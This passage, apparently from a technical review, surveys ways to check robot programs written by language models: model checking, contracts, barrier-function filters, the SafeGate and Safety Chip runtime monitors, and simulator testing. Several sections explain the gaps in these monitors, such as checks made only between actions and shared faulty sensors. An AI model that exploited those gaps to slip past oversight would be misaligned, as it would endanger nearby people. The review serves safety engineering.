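Yang and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025, and the new abstract claims, without any conditions, that verified programs obey the safety rules however they are combined. The apple and cup programs show that this can't be true of every safety rule, so a correct version of the theorem needs a condition that excludes such cases.

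### A condition that repairs the theorem

One such condition replaces the second one. If h is any history that the first program can leave behind when it hands over, and r is any run that satisfies the rule and starts the way the second program starts, then h followed by r must also satisfy the rule.

Every run of the second program is one of these runs r, so the sequence is safe. The condition holds for the person rule as long as the robot stands still at the start of the second program. It fails for the single pick-up rule because h and r can each contain one pick.

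Some rules that depend on the whole history do meet the condition. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the example of a drinks machine that must never have released more drinks than it has received coins. Suppose two programs each satisfy this rule when started with no coins received and no drinks released. When the second program takes over from the first, the machine has received at least as many coins as it has released drinks, so the second can release at least as many drinks without breaking the rule as its own proof assumed. Starting from zero is therefore the worst case for this rule, whereas it is the best case for the single pick-up rule, because an earlier pick-up would use up the allowance.

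When the condition is false, an engineer can still avoid checking every sequence. The automaton for the rule allowing a single pick-up has three states: "no pick so far", "one pick so far", and "broken". The engineer checks each program from each of the first two states and records the states it can end in. The cup program is safe when it starts from "no pick so far" but breaks the rule when it starts from "one pick so far". Ten programs need 20 checks, and the engineer can then use the recorded states to tell whether any sequence of them is safe without another search. Rules that involve more history need more states and more checks.

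The difference matters in practice because of the rules people write for robots. "Never drive towards a person" concerns consecutive steps, but a limit on the number of doses, deliveries or attempts applies to the total across several programs.

### What the checker found in generated programs

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs. The first task was to make a Jackal, a small four-wheeled outdoor robot, turn right at an intersection. Yang and colleagues generated programs with different random seeds and examined two of them. One stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. The model checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. On the real robot, this program sent a driving command while a pedestrian was in view. The other program passed the check, and the robot made the turn safely.

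In the second task, an indoor Jackal had to fetch a backpack from the lounge. The robot has no arm, so it has to ask someone to load the backpack. The rule allows it to ask only when a person and the backpack are both there. In one program, the robot asked each person it met in turn. The checker found a run in which the first person says no and takes the backpack, and the robot then asks the next person to load it even though it is gone. Few people would think to test this case, but the checker found it because the permissive sensor model lets the backpack disappear at any step, which also causes false alarms.

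A second program for this task passed, but the paper's definition of the product allows the sensor reading to change between the robot's check and its question. Any program that ever asks could then ask when the backpack has gone, so none could satisfy the rule. For one to pass, the researchers' conversion must treat the question and the check before it as a single step. This is reasonable if the robot speaks straight after looking, but the proof depends on it.

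Yang and colleagues also joined several verified manoeuvres, such as driving straight and turning left, into one long drive. In the one run they show, the outdoor robot satisfied the pedestrian rule throughout. The theorem's flaw doesn't affect this rule, and a single run is weak evidence either way.

### Training on programs that pass

The researchers then used the checker to select training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for simple driving tasks, such as going straight for ten metres or making a 60-degree left turn. The checker tested each program against three rules, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 programs that passed all three. They tested the fine-tuned model on other driving tasks, then on two robots with different functions and rules.

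| Robot | Rule | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor Jackal | No driving command at the step after it observes a pedestrian | Training |
| Outdoor Jackal | No driving command at the step after it observes a car | Training |
| Outdoor Jackal | No stop at the step after it observes a stop sign with no pedestrian or car | Training |
| Indoor Jackal | No request for help unless a person and the backpack are both there | New robot |
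| Spot robot dog | No navigating at the step after it observes a person | New robot |
| Spot robot dog | No navigating at the step after it observes the target with no person | New robot |
| Spot robot dog | No signal at the step after it fails to observe the target | New robot |

The third rule translates the printed formula, `G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → X ¬stop)`. It forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when the road is clear, which is the opposite of normal driving. The researchers may have meant that the robot shouldn't stop when there is no pedestrian, car or stop sign, which is the formula without the second ¬. If they used the formula as printed, the fine-tuning taught the model to drive through stop signs, and the checker counted this as an improvement.

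On the new driving tasks, the probability that a program satisfied the rules rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. For the indoor robot and the robot dog, it rose by 30 percent on average. These increases are probably in percentage points, though the paper doesn't make this clear. The 2025 revision also reports a 30 percent increase.

The result on the new robots comes from two tasks, with 20 programs for each. At that sample size, the estimate of a true 50% rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the backpack rule was part of the training. If it was, the indoor robot would be less of a new test.

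On the driving tasks, giving the original GPT-4o-mini one example program in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning it. This suggests that the model could already write a program that checks for pedestrians before each driving command, and mainly needed an example of what the researchers wanted. Current models are much stronger, so they may gain less from fine-tuning on tasks this simple. A small model that runs on the robot may still benefit.

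In the revised paper, Yang and colleagues also apply the composition theorem to training. They train the model to generate only safe components, reasoning that any combination of them will be safe, and report that this takes half as long as training on full programs. This approach is sound for rules about neighbouring steps if the joins between components are safe. For the single pick-up rule, a model could learn to write components that each pass but fail when combined, so the full program would still need its own check.

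### A language model as the reviewer

VerifyLLM, a system from 2025, also uses temporal logic to check a robot's plan before the robot runs it, but it doesn't use a model checker. A language model first translates the user's instruction into a formula. A language model then uses the formula as a guide to check the planned actions for gaps and for steps that don't make sense in that order.

Such a reviewer might notice that a plan to fetch milk has the robot take the carton without opening the fridge. A model checker would find this only if someone had written a rule requiring the fridge to be open first. The reviewer can draw on general knowledge of kitchens and read plans that don't fit the rules for conversion to an automaton. This makes it useful for household tasks, where writing down every precondition is impractical.

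But the formula is only part of what the reviewer reads. No algorithm checks every run of the plan, so approval is one model's opinion, and a second review of the same plan may give a different answer. In the backpack example, the reviewer would have to think of the case where the person says no and walks off with the bag. It might, but its approval wouldn't show whether it had.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, a paper on robot planning, criticises systems that rely on "other unreliable LLMs for safety checks" and verifiers that reject unsafe plans without helping the planner find a safe one. Its own system uses logic to judge plans and explains to the planner what caused the failure. A language model can also review the plan first, while it is easy to change, and suggest rules that nobody had written down. If an engineer turns "open the fridge before taking the milk"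 into a formula, the model checker can test every later program against it.

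## Checking motion and checking while the robot runs

The finite-state proof of the repaired apple program treats the drive to the kitchen as a single step, but the robot may travel ten metres and pass several people on the way. To check what happens during the drive, an engineer has to describe `go_to` in metres and seconds. Some of this checking can happen before the robot moves, but the rest has to wait until the program is running, when the robot has a map and the locations of things around it.

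### Contracts on primitives

A contract states what must be true before a call, what the primitive keeps true during it, and what will be true afterwards. For `go_to`, it might say:

- Before: the robot is standing still, and nobody is within 0.55 m.
- During: the robot drives at 1 m/s or slower, and stays far enough from every person to stop in time.
- After: the robot is standing still at its destination and is holding whatever it held before.

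The 0.55 m figure is the robot's stopping distance at its full speed of 1 m/s. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, it travels 0.3 m before it starts to brake. Braking from speed v with deceleration a takes another v²/2a, which is 0.25 m at full speed with a deceleration of 2 m/s². With the same reaction time and deceleration, the stopping distance at speed v is 0.3v + v²/4 metres, or about 0.21 m at half speed.

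This calculation assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.2 m in the 0.8 seconds it takes to stop, so `go_to` would have to keep the robot 1.75 m away from them. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead, a robot at full speed can't stop in time, whatever its contract requires. It would have to slow to about 0.6 m/s wherever a door might hide a person.

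The temporal logic in the earlier rules can't express this contract because it measures time in steps rather than seconds. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which compares measured quantities with thresholds over intervals of time. For example, `G[0,30] (distance ≥ 0.55)` requires the robot to keep a distance of at least 0.55 m for the next 30 seconds. Each run also gets a score, which here is the smallest distance minus the threshold. If the smallest distance was 0.70 m, the score is 0.15. A negative score shows how badly the robot broke the rule.

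With contracts in place, an engineer has to show that the precondition of each call follows from what came earlier in the program. A solver such as Z3 does this by searching for a state that fits everything established so far but makes the precondition false. If there is no such state, the precondition always holds.

For example, `place("apple")` requires the robot to be holding an apple. The contract for `pick` guarantees that the robot ends up holding it, and the contract for `go_to` guarantees that the robot still holds whatever it held before. No state satisfies both contracts and leaves the gripper empty, so the check passes. If the engineer forgets the `go_to` guarantee, the contracts allow the robot to lose the apple on the way to the table. The solver finds a state where this happens, and the check fails.

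The solver assumes that `go_to` and `pick` satisfy their contracts, so engineers have to test that they do. They only have to test this once, and can then check each new program in seconds.

### SafeGate's contracts for whole tasks

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) puts conditions like these on a whole task. Its system, SafeGate, first uses a language model to list the hazards in a command, considering the action, the surroundings and the person it serves. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user for more information.

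Each hazard that SafeGate recognises has a template, which the researchers wrote with ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, in mind. The templates contain three kinds of condition:

- Invariants must be true in every state.
- Guards must be true before particular actions.
- Abort conditions describe dangers, and stop the robot if they become true.

If the command is to take hot coffee to a child, a guard might require a lid on the cup before the robot hands it over. SafeGate fills in the names of the objects, collects the conditions into one contract and passes it to a planner. A verifier then steps through the finished plan symbolically. It tracks what the robot is holding, where things are, which doors are open and how far away people are, and checks the conditions at each step. If repeated repairs don't fix a violation, SafeGate rejects the command.

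A monitor checks the same contract while the robot works, but only between actions. It evaluates guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. If a rule requires the robot to stay at least 0.55 m from people, the monitor would check it when the robot finishes driving to the kitchen, but not while it is in the corridor. The finite-state proof has the same gap.

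In tests on 230 written commands, SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe ones and none of 100 unsafe ones. SELP, the planner that votes among formulas, authorised 26 of the unsafe commands, and RoboGuard, another safety system, authorised 39. GPT-4o alone also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as fetching a bottle with unknown contents, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It did so for 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

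Those tests covered only the hazard analysis and the decision to authorise, so they don't measure how well the contracts work. In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot and report that they were useful, but give no figures.

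### Barrier conditions for continuous motion

To keep its distance in the corridor, the robot needs a check inside `go_to` that runs many times a second. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a widely used method. An engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 in exactly the states that count as safe. The controller must then always satisfy this condition:

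dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows other increasing functions of h. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but only slowly when it is close. At the boundary, where h is zero, h cannot fall at all.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a person standing in the corridor. Let d be the distance between them in metres, and let h = d − 0.5. When the robot drives straight towards the person at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, 0.5 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, so it never reaches the half-metre line.

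A safety filter uses this condition to correct another controller. In each cycle, it replaces that controller's command with the closest one that satisfies the condition. If the original command is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes these filters as the main way to override or adjust a model's commands before they reach the motors.

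Ames and colleagues prove that a controller that satisfies the condition keeps the robot in the safe states if it starts there. If noise pushes the robot out, the condition also drives it back. The proof makes several assumptions about the robot:

- Its motion follows the equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The command's effect is therefore linear, and neither f nor g can jump abruptly.
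- In every state, the robot can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.
- The filter knows the state and the equation. The proof makes no allowance for errors in either.

The second assumption is easy to break. With α = 10, the robot in the corridor is allowed to drive at 1 m/s until it is 0.6 m from the person. That would be fine if it could change speed instantly, but the robot with the contract needs 0.55 m to stop, so it would end up 5 cm from the person. An engineer could choose a smaller α, which makes the robot slow down earlier, or include the robot's speed and braking limits in the model.

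Moving people make the condition harder to meet. If someone walks towards the robot at 1 m/s and is 1 m away, then with α = 1 the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s. If a wall behind the robot stops it from backing away, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

A real robot also has to build h from its sensor readings. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) do this for legged robots. They turn the readings into a map of occupied cells, then compute h as a smooth function that is zero at the edges of obstacles and positive in free space. One filter uses h to plan a short path, and a second corrects the velocity command in real time. Their guarantee for the whole robot assumes that its legs follow velocity commands accurately.

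The map's accuracy matters at least as much as the mathematics. Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled a ball through a scene and used an overhead video to see which cells were occupied. A map that simply marked each sensor reading contained 11% of the occupied cells. Their map, which combines readings from neighbouring cells and recent moments, contained 98%. A robot whose filter used the first map could satisfy the barrier condition at every moment and still hit the ball.

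### VeBot: check a stretch, run it, update the map

Contracts and barrier conditions deal with the primitives, but the program calling them may depend on a room the robot hasn't seen yet. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, which checks as much of the program as the current map allows, runs that part, and uses what the robot has seen to check the next part.

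The language model writes in a small robot control language. Each instruction is a command with a few arguments, such as driving to a position or grasping an object. The apple program might look like this:

```
slam;
goto 4,1,90;
items = get_objects;
if "apple" in items:
    approach "apple";
    grasp "apple";
    approach "table";
    set_end 0.4,0,0.8;
    set_grip 0.8;
```

`slam` starts the robot's mapping and localisation, and the numbers after `goto` are two coordinates and a direction. The last two lines move the gripper over the table and open it. The language hides the details of sensors and motors but keeps Python's `if` and `while`, so programs aren't guaranteed to finish.

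A compiler checks the program in three passes:

1. The lexical check splits the text into words, numbers and symbols. It rejects a number such as 123.23.45 and a name that begins with a digit.
2. The syntactic check tests whether these pieces form valid instructions. It rejects `goto 4,1;` because `goto` needs three numbers.
3. The semantic check looks at how instructions fit together. It rejects a variable that the program never defined, an argument of the wrong type, and a `goto` with no `slam` before it.

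The compiler collects every error instead of stopping at the first, and sends the model the line number, faulty text and cause of each one. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025) describes another robot language and compiler from the same university, which also return errors to the model.

The compiler then turns the program into a control-flow graph, which shows the order of the instructions and where they branch. A second verifier checks each instruction in the graph against the robot's current map, position and list of detected objects. A movement must not cause a collision, and an object to be grasped must be within the arm's reach. When an instruction passes, the verifier updates its data to reflect the expected result before checking the next one.

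With the apple program, this could happen as follows:

1. `slam` passes, but the kitchen is outside the mapped area, so the verifier can't tell whether the robot can get there. In place of `goto`, it adds a drive to the nearest reachable point on the map.
2. The robot makes this drive and maps more of the house. The verifier returns to `goto`, which now passes, and so does `get_objects`.
3. The verifier can't predict which branch of the `if` the robot will take, so it waits while the robot drives to the kitchen and looks.
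4. The robot sees an apple. The verifier checks the instructions for picking it up and taking it to the table.
5. If a chair blocks the only route to the table, the verifier reports the problem and the model rewrites the rest of the program.

The robot can set off before a complete, verified program exists, and the model may have to fix the program while the robot is already holding the apple. VeBot also checks only a fixed list of preconditions and doesn't let users add their own specifications, so it would accept a second `grasp` that breaks the single pick-up rule. If someone steps into the robot's path after the verifier has approved a `goto`, the algorithm doesn't check the route again until the robot arrives. Nie and colleagues leave this kind of re-checking for future work.

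Nie and colleagues tested VeBot on 35 simulated household tasks, seven each in object manipulation, navigation, fetching things, interaction with people, and vague requests such as "I am thirsty". It succeeded on over 88% of them with each of five language models, while none of the three comparison methods reached 60%. They report the number of repairs for each type of task, but not the success rate. With Qwen-8B, the smallest model, each type took one to three repairs on average.

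The researchers also ran 15 tasks on a real robot with an arm on a wheeled base. In the table below, the second column shows Code as Policies with a single attempt, and the third shows it with Python's error messages and up to five repairs. ProgPrompt also has the model write checks into its own code.

| Language model | Code as Policies | With error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot | VeBot's average repairs |
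|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20% | 33% | 33% | 80% | 1.87 |
| Qwen-14B | 27% | 47% | 47% | 87% | 1.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33% | 40% | 47% | 87% | 1.40 |
| Qwen-32B | 33% | 40% | 53% | 87% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 47% | 53% | 93% | 1.20 |

VeBot's best and worst results differ by only two tasks, so a model small enough to run locally did almost as well as GPT-4o. But all the real tasks took place in a single room, which leaves less unknown territory to explore. Nie and colleagues also didn't test VeBot with individual parts removed, so it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from the language, the error messages or the map.

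"Success" here means that the program ran without an error or a runtime failure after at most five repairs. The definition doesn't require the program to do what the user asked, so a robot that fetches a book in response to "I am thirsty" would count as a success.

### Exploring before the main task

VeBot explores to fill in its map. A robot may also need to find out whether a drawer is locked or which of two red objects is the tomato. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyRo, which looks for such missing facts before it starts the main task.

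In NeSyRo, a language model writes a specification and a program from the user's instruction, and Z3 checks the program against the specification. This can catch a wrong argument or a missing step, but not an instruction that the model misread both times. NeSyRo then scores each skill in the program in turn by multiplying two numbers. The first is a small language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is in the situation. The second comes from a planner and is 1 if what the robot knows satisfies the skill's preconditions, and 0 otherwise.

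If the product is too low, the main model writes a short program to find out more, for example by checking whether a drawer opens. That program goes through the same checks before it runs. NeSyRo then rewrites the doubtful part of the main program using the new information.

NeSyRo's advantage over Code as Policies was largest when the robot had the least information. In simulation, with more than half of the essential facts missing, NeSyRo succeeded 61% of the time on average across four types of task, compared with 18% for Code as Policies. With all the facts, the averages were 86% and 73%. Both methods used GPT-4o-mini in these tests. With o3, a stronger model, NeSyRo still led by 75% to 45% on long tasks with missing facts.

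On a real robot arm, NeSyRo succeeded 58% of the time and Code as Policies 11%. Ahn and colleagues also counted actions the robot couldn't undo, which is a more direct measure of safety. Code as Policies took 53 of these and NeSyRo took 7. NeSyRo still took 6 when it had all the facts from the start, so missing information probably explains few of the 7. Even with full information, tasks that required pressing a light switch succeeded only 20% of the time, mostly because the arm pressed inaccurately, which no check on the program would fix.

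Exploring can also do damage. Some of NeSyRo's exploratory programs open drawers or turn on lights, and their only safeguard is a list of preconditions and effects that people wrote beforehand.

### Blocking one action at a time

*Plug in the Safety Chip* describes a monitor for robots whose language model issues one call at a time. The monitor runs an automaton for the safety rules alongside the model. When the model proposes an action, the monitor determines which propositions would become true and advances the automaton. If the result would break a rule, the monitor blocks the action and prompts the model for another, with an explanation of the violation.

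Under the single pick-up rule, if the robot picks up an apple and then tries to pick up a cup, the monitor blocks the second pick-up because the automaton has recorded the first. The monitor can also enforce some rules that require an action. If a rule requires the robot to close the fridge after opening it, the monitor won't let the robot finish while the fridge is open.

The researchers compared the Safety Chip with a language model that had the same rules in its prompt. All the systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models would probably follow rules in a prompt better. On realistic household tasks in simulation, the model with the rules in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs. The Safety Chip followed them in 94% of runs when a language model translated the rules into formulas, and in 100% after experts had checked the formulas. On a Spot robot dog with up to ten rules per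 task, the rates were 34% for the model with rules in its prompt, 55% for Code as Policies and 100% for the Safety Chip.

The 100% follows almost directly from the design. The researchers assumed that the system always knows which propositions are true and what each action will do, and that the real robot has no mechanical failures. Under those assumptions, a monitor that blocks every forbidden action can't fail, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The more informative result is that the Spot still completed 98% of its tasks with the monitor in place.

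### When stopping is not safe

Most monitors respond to a problem by stopping the robot. SafeGate's monitor then rejects every later action until the task ends. This prevents a language model from overriding the stop, but it also prevents the robot from making the situation safe. A robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil over the edge of a stove can't put it down, and one that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out.

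An engineer can give the monitor another response, such as lowering the load or backing into an open space. That response needs its own contract. The monitor also has to start the response while it is still possible, which may be well before any rule is broken. For example, a robot carrying a pan might have to stay within two seconds of a surface where it can set the pan down.

A monitor also can't react to anything the sensors miss, such as a glass door that the laser passes through. Adding more rules doesn't help when they all use the same faulty input.

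For these reasons, robot safety standards don't leave emergency stopping to the task program. ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots call for stop functions in a safety-rated part of the control system. A protective stop responds to a device such as a laser scanner, and an emergency stop responds to a person pressing a button. Depending on the hazard, a stop may cut the power at once, cut it after braking, or leave it on so that an arm doesn't drop its load. Engineers rate these functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, and a common target, performance level d in ISO 13849, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. *Plug in the Safety Chip* names industrial safety standards as a goal but leaves compliance out of scope. For robots that count as machinery, the EU's Machinery Directive requires a stop control that takes priority over starting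 and, with few exceptions, an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive in January 2027. A safety-rated scanner can stop the robot when someone steps into the corridor during `go_to`, even if the camera's detector misses them, but it can't tell whether the robot is about to pick up a second apple.

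## Testing generated programs in simulators

Running a generated program in a simulator can expose mistakes, such as trying to pick up an apple that isn't there, before the program reaches a robot. A protective stop can keep the robot from hitting someone, but it doesn't address such mistakes. The simulator needs a world to run the program in, but nobody knows which objects and rooms the program will mention until the model has written it.

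### A kitchen without apples

A simulator can test the order of a program's calls without simulating physics by replacing each primitive with a function that reads or changes a list of facts, such as where the robot is and what it is holding. For example, `go_to("kitchen")` changes the robot's location at once, and `pick("apple")` succeeds if the apple is in the same room and the gripper is empty.

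Suppose an engineer has written a fixed list of facts for an office with meeting rooms, markers and staplers. The apple program fails on its first line because the office has no kitchen. If the engineer adds a kitchen but no apple, the program passes because `is_in_room("apple")` always returns false, so the robot never tries to pick anything up. A correct program for "bring me the apple from the kitchen" would still fail, because it calls `pick` without first checking for the apple.

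The engineer could add an apple by hand for one program, but not for a large collection. Hu and colleagues used Robo-Instruct to build a training set of about 5,000 programs, which mention roughly 1,000 different locations and over 900 different objects.

### Inventing the world as the program runs

Robo-Instruct starts each run with a world that contains only the robot's starting position. It adds a place or an object when the program first mentions it, and works out what kind of thing it is from the call. With the apple program, this happens as follows:

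1. `go_to` accepts only locations, so "kitchen" must be a location. The simulator adds it and moves the robot there.
2. `is_in_room` accepts only objects, so "apple" must be an object. The simulator decides at random whether the kitchen has one and returns that answer.
3. If there is no apple, the program ends without an error.
4. If there is one, `pick("apple")` requires the apple to be in the room and the gripper to be empty. Both are true, so the robot now holds the apple. The simulator marks the apple's presence in the kitchen as undefined, because it doesn't count apples and there may be another.
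5. The simulator adds "table" as a location and moves the robot there. It then checks that the robot is holding an apple before letting `place` succeed.

Hu and colleagues accept the program only if all 100 of its runs finish without an error.

Here is a faulty version that looks for the apple but ignores the answer:

```python
go_to("kitchen")
found = is_in_room("apple")
pick("apple")
```

About half the invented kitchens have no apple, so `pick` fails and Robo-Instruct rejects the program. It also rejects a program that calls `pick("apple")` and then `go_to("apple")`, because an apple can't be both an object and a location. This check can be too strict, since a program that looks for a table with `is_in_room("table")` and then drives to it would fail in the same way. Hu and colleagues say the method can handle richer types, however.

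Some of the faults that simulator testing finds are hard to spot by reading the program. In one program, the robot collects toys from several rooms and takes them to the living room, but puts a toy down only if it sees none there already. It puts down the first toy as intended, but keeps holding the second and then fails when it tries to pick up a third.

When Robo-Instruct rejects a program, the language model writes another for the same instruction, up to three times. Without these retries, about 51% of the programs contained errors. Even with ten retries, about 15% of the instructions had no valid program.

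### A program that never looks

A program might also call `pick("apple")` without looking for an apple. The paper gives two versions of the algorithm, which treat this case differently. In the first, the primitive determines how to fill in a missing fact, so `pick` can assume that the apple is there. In the second, the missing fact gets a random value, so the program would fail about half the time. One example program in the language model's prompt fetches a red marker from a supply room without checking that it is there, so Hu and colleagues probably used the first version.

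Assuming the apple is there makes sense for "bring me the apple from the kitchen", because the user has said there is one. It is a mistake for "pick up an apple if you see one here", since it lets the program pass the test while breaking the presence rule.

Hu and colleagues fix such mismatches by changing the instruction rather than the program. A language model lists the primitives the program calls, describes step by step what the program does, and writes an instruction to match. "Pick up an apple if you see one here" might become "Pick up the apple". The new pair is better training data because the program now matches the instruction, assuming the language model described the program correctly. But an engineer testing a program for a real user can't do this, since the user still wants the robot to check for an apple before trying to pick it up.

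When a program passes Robo-Instruct, its calls are consistent with each other, but someone still has to write a test for the task to find out whether the program does it.

### RoboEval: a test for each task

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* introduced RoboEval, a benchmark that tests generated programs in a simulator. It has 16 tasks for a service robot, each worded in five ways, for a total of 80 prompts. Each task has several simulated worlds, and each world has its own rules that a correct run must satisfy. The simulator records the sequence of calls the program makes, and an evaluator checks it against the rules.

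The rules cover the robot's actions as well as its final answer. If the task is to count the conference rooms that have no markers, the robot must go to each room and look, because a program could otherwise pass by announcing the right number without visiting any of them.

Using several worlds also keeps the rules short. One task is to ask Alice in her office whether she would like lunch and, if so, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. A single temporal formula would have to cover both answers. RoboEval has one world in which Alice says yes and another in which she says no. In the first, the robot must go to her office, ask about lunch and then tell her where to meet. In the second, it must ask but then not mention meeting.

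The researchers tested five language models from 2023 and sorted the failures into three groups:

- Python errors, such as using a variable that the program never defined.
- Calls the robot can't carry out, such as driving to a room that doesn't exist.
- Programs that run without an error but break the rules for the task.

Many failures in the last group came from the instruction "come back and tell me". The programs didn't record where the robot had started, so the robot couldn't return. The researchers traced this partly by removing rules. When they dropped the rules about where the robot went and kept the ones about common sense, scores rose considerably on tasks that required common sense, such as knowing that beef jerky is savoury. The low scores under the full set of rules had suggested that the models lacked this knowledge.

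They also tried a simpler forerunner of Robo-Instruct's filter. They ran each program five times in a simulator with the building's known rooms and randomly placed people and objects, and had the model write a new program if there was an error. This improved the scores of all five models. However, it could detect only the first two kinds of failure, so a program that never sent the robot back would still pass.

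### Training a small model on programs that pass

Hu and colleagues used RoboEval to test whether filtered programs make better training data. Their baseline was Self-Instruct, in which a language model invents tasks and solutions from a few examples. The table shows results for CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4.5 for comparison. The first two columns of results come from one program per prompt, and the last two from programs sampled with some randomness.

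| Training data | Success, one program per prompt | Prompts solved, out of 80 | Success, sampled programs | Programs that end in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32 | 39% | 38% |
| Self-Instruct | 55% | 44 | 53% | 21% |
| Self-Instruct without unsolvable tasks | 60% | 48 | 58% | 23% |
| Same, with rewritten instructions | 58.75% | 47 | 60% | 23% |
| Same, with verified programs | 63.75% | 51 | 64% | 14% |
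| Full Robo-Instruct method | 68.75% | 55 | 66% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5, no extra training | 88.75% | 71 | 88% | not reported |

Each prompt is worth 1.25 percentage points, so some of these rows differ by only a few prompts. Verifying the programs gained three prompts over only removing unsolvable tasks, and also rewriting the instructions gained four more. Rewriting the instructions without verifying the programs lost one prompt. The prompts are not independent, because each task is described in five different ways, so a model that learns to handle one more task could gain all five prompts.

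The sampled programs reduce the effect of luck in what the model writes, though they come from the same 16 tasks. Across these programs, verification adds about six points and rewriting adds about two more, so the case for verification is stronger.

The overall gain is more convincing. The researchers repeated the comparison with three other small models. With one program per prompt, the full method beat Self-Instruct by 6 to 14 points on all four models. But they designed Robo-Instruct's constraints to match the primitives in RoboEval, so a robot with other functions would need its own constraints and test.

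The trained CodeLlama generated text about 11 times as fast as GPT-4.5, which is now an old model, but solved 16 fewer prompts.

### What 100 clean runs show

If a program fails with probability p in each independent run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A program that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

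| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. Five runs, as in the RoboEval filter, are enough to catch a program that usually fails, but they show little about how often a mostly reliable program fails.

The bound covers only what the simulator varies, and in Robo-Instruct's worlds the gripper never drops anything.

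An overall failure rate of 3% can also hide a branch that always fails. If the program takes some branch once in 100 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs never reach it. An engineer can find untested branches by recording which lines ran.

Choosing programs by their test results also weakens the evidence that they work. Out of 1,000 programs that each fail 3% of the time, about 48 will pass 100 runs by luck. A team that generates many programs and keeps the ones that pass should test them again in new simulated worlds. A program that an agent has repaired until it passes also needs new tests, so ASPIRE uses separate seeds for debugging and testing.

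### Testing a composition of motion primitives

The same statistics can apply to a program together with the motion of its primitives. In *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) had ChatGPT arrange primitives into a directed graph, where each edge leads to the next primitive and determines its parameters. Each primitive has a contract that specifies the parameters it accepts in the robot's current state and the set of states it should end in.

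The contracts allow a run to be scored automatically. After each primitive, a check called a certificate tests whether the robot ended in the set of states specified in the contract. The run counts as a success if the graph finishes and every certificate holds.

Benton and colleagues show that if the graph passes N runs from starting conditions drawn uniformly at random, it will succeed from at least a fraction 1 − ε of all permitted starting conditions, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With N = 100 and ε = 3%, the confidence is 95%, the bound from the table. "Verified" here refers to this kind of statistical bound rather than a proof.

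In one demonstration, a simulated robot explored a ten-by-ten grid with 30 obstacles until it found a goal, then travelled between the goal and its starting point five times. It had two primitives, one to drive to a cell and one to label the cells around it. The certificates check that the robot reached each cell it drove to and labelled the cells correctly. They don't check the number of trips, so a graph that made only four would pass. An engineer would have to add a rule for the whole task, as RoboEval does.

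Testing a whole program gives a tighter bound on its failure rate than testing its parts. If an engineer tests five primitives separately and each completes 100 runs without a failure, each might still fail 3% of the time, and a program that chains all five might fail about 15% of the time. If the whole chain completes 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 3%. Those runs don't bound the failure rate of a different chain, but the engineer can reuse tests of single primitives if the new program calls them in similar situations.

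The uniform distribution is another limitation. Three percent of the starting conditions might include every crowded corridor, and a robot in a busy house could encounter those conditions every day.

### Looking for failures directly

Random runs are a slow way to find a rare fault. In one task, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a program that would check an office for a table, a chair and a monitor, then borrow any missing items from Jason. If more than one item was missing, the program carried the first one back and then tried to pick up the next in the office where it was missing, instead of returning to Jason's office for it.

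This fault appears only if at least two items are missing, Jason is in, and he agrees to lend the first two. If a simulator answered each of these questions with a fair coin flip, one run in 16 would expose the fault. Five runs would miss it 72% of the time, and 100 runs would almost never miss it. But each extra condition halves the chance of exposing a fault, so one that required ten specific answers would appear in one run in 1,024, and 100 runs would miss it 91% of the time.

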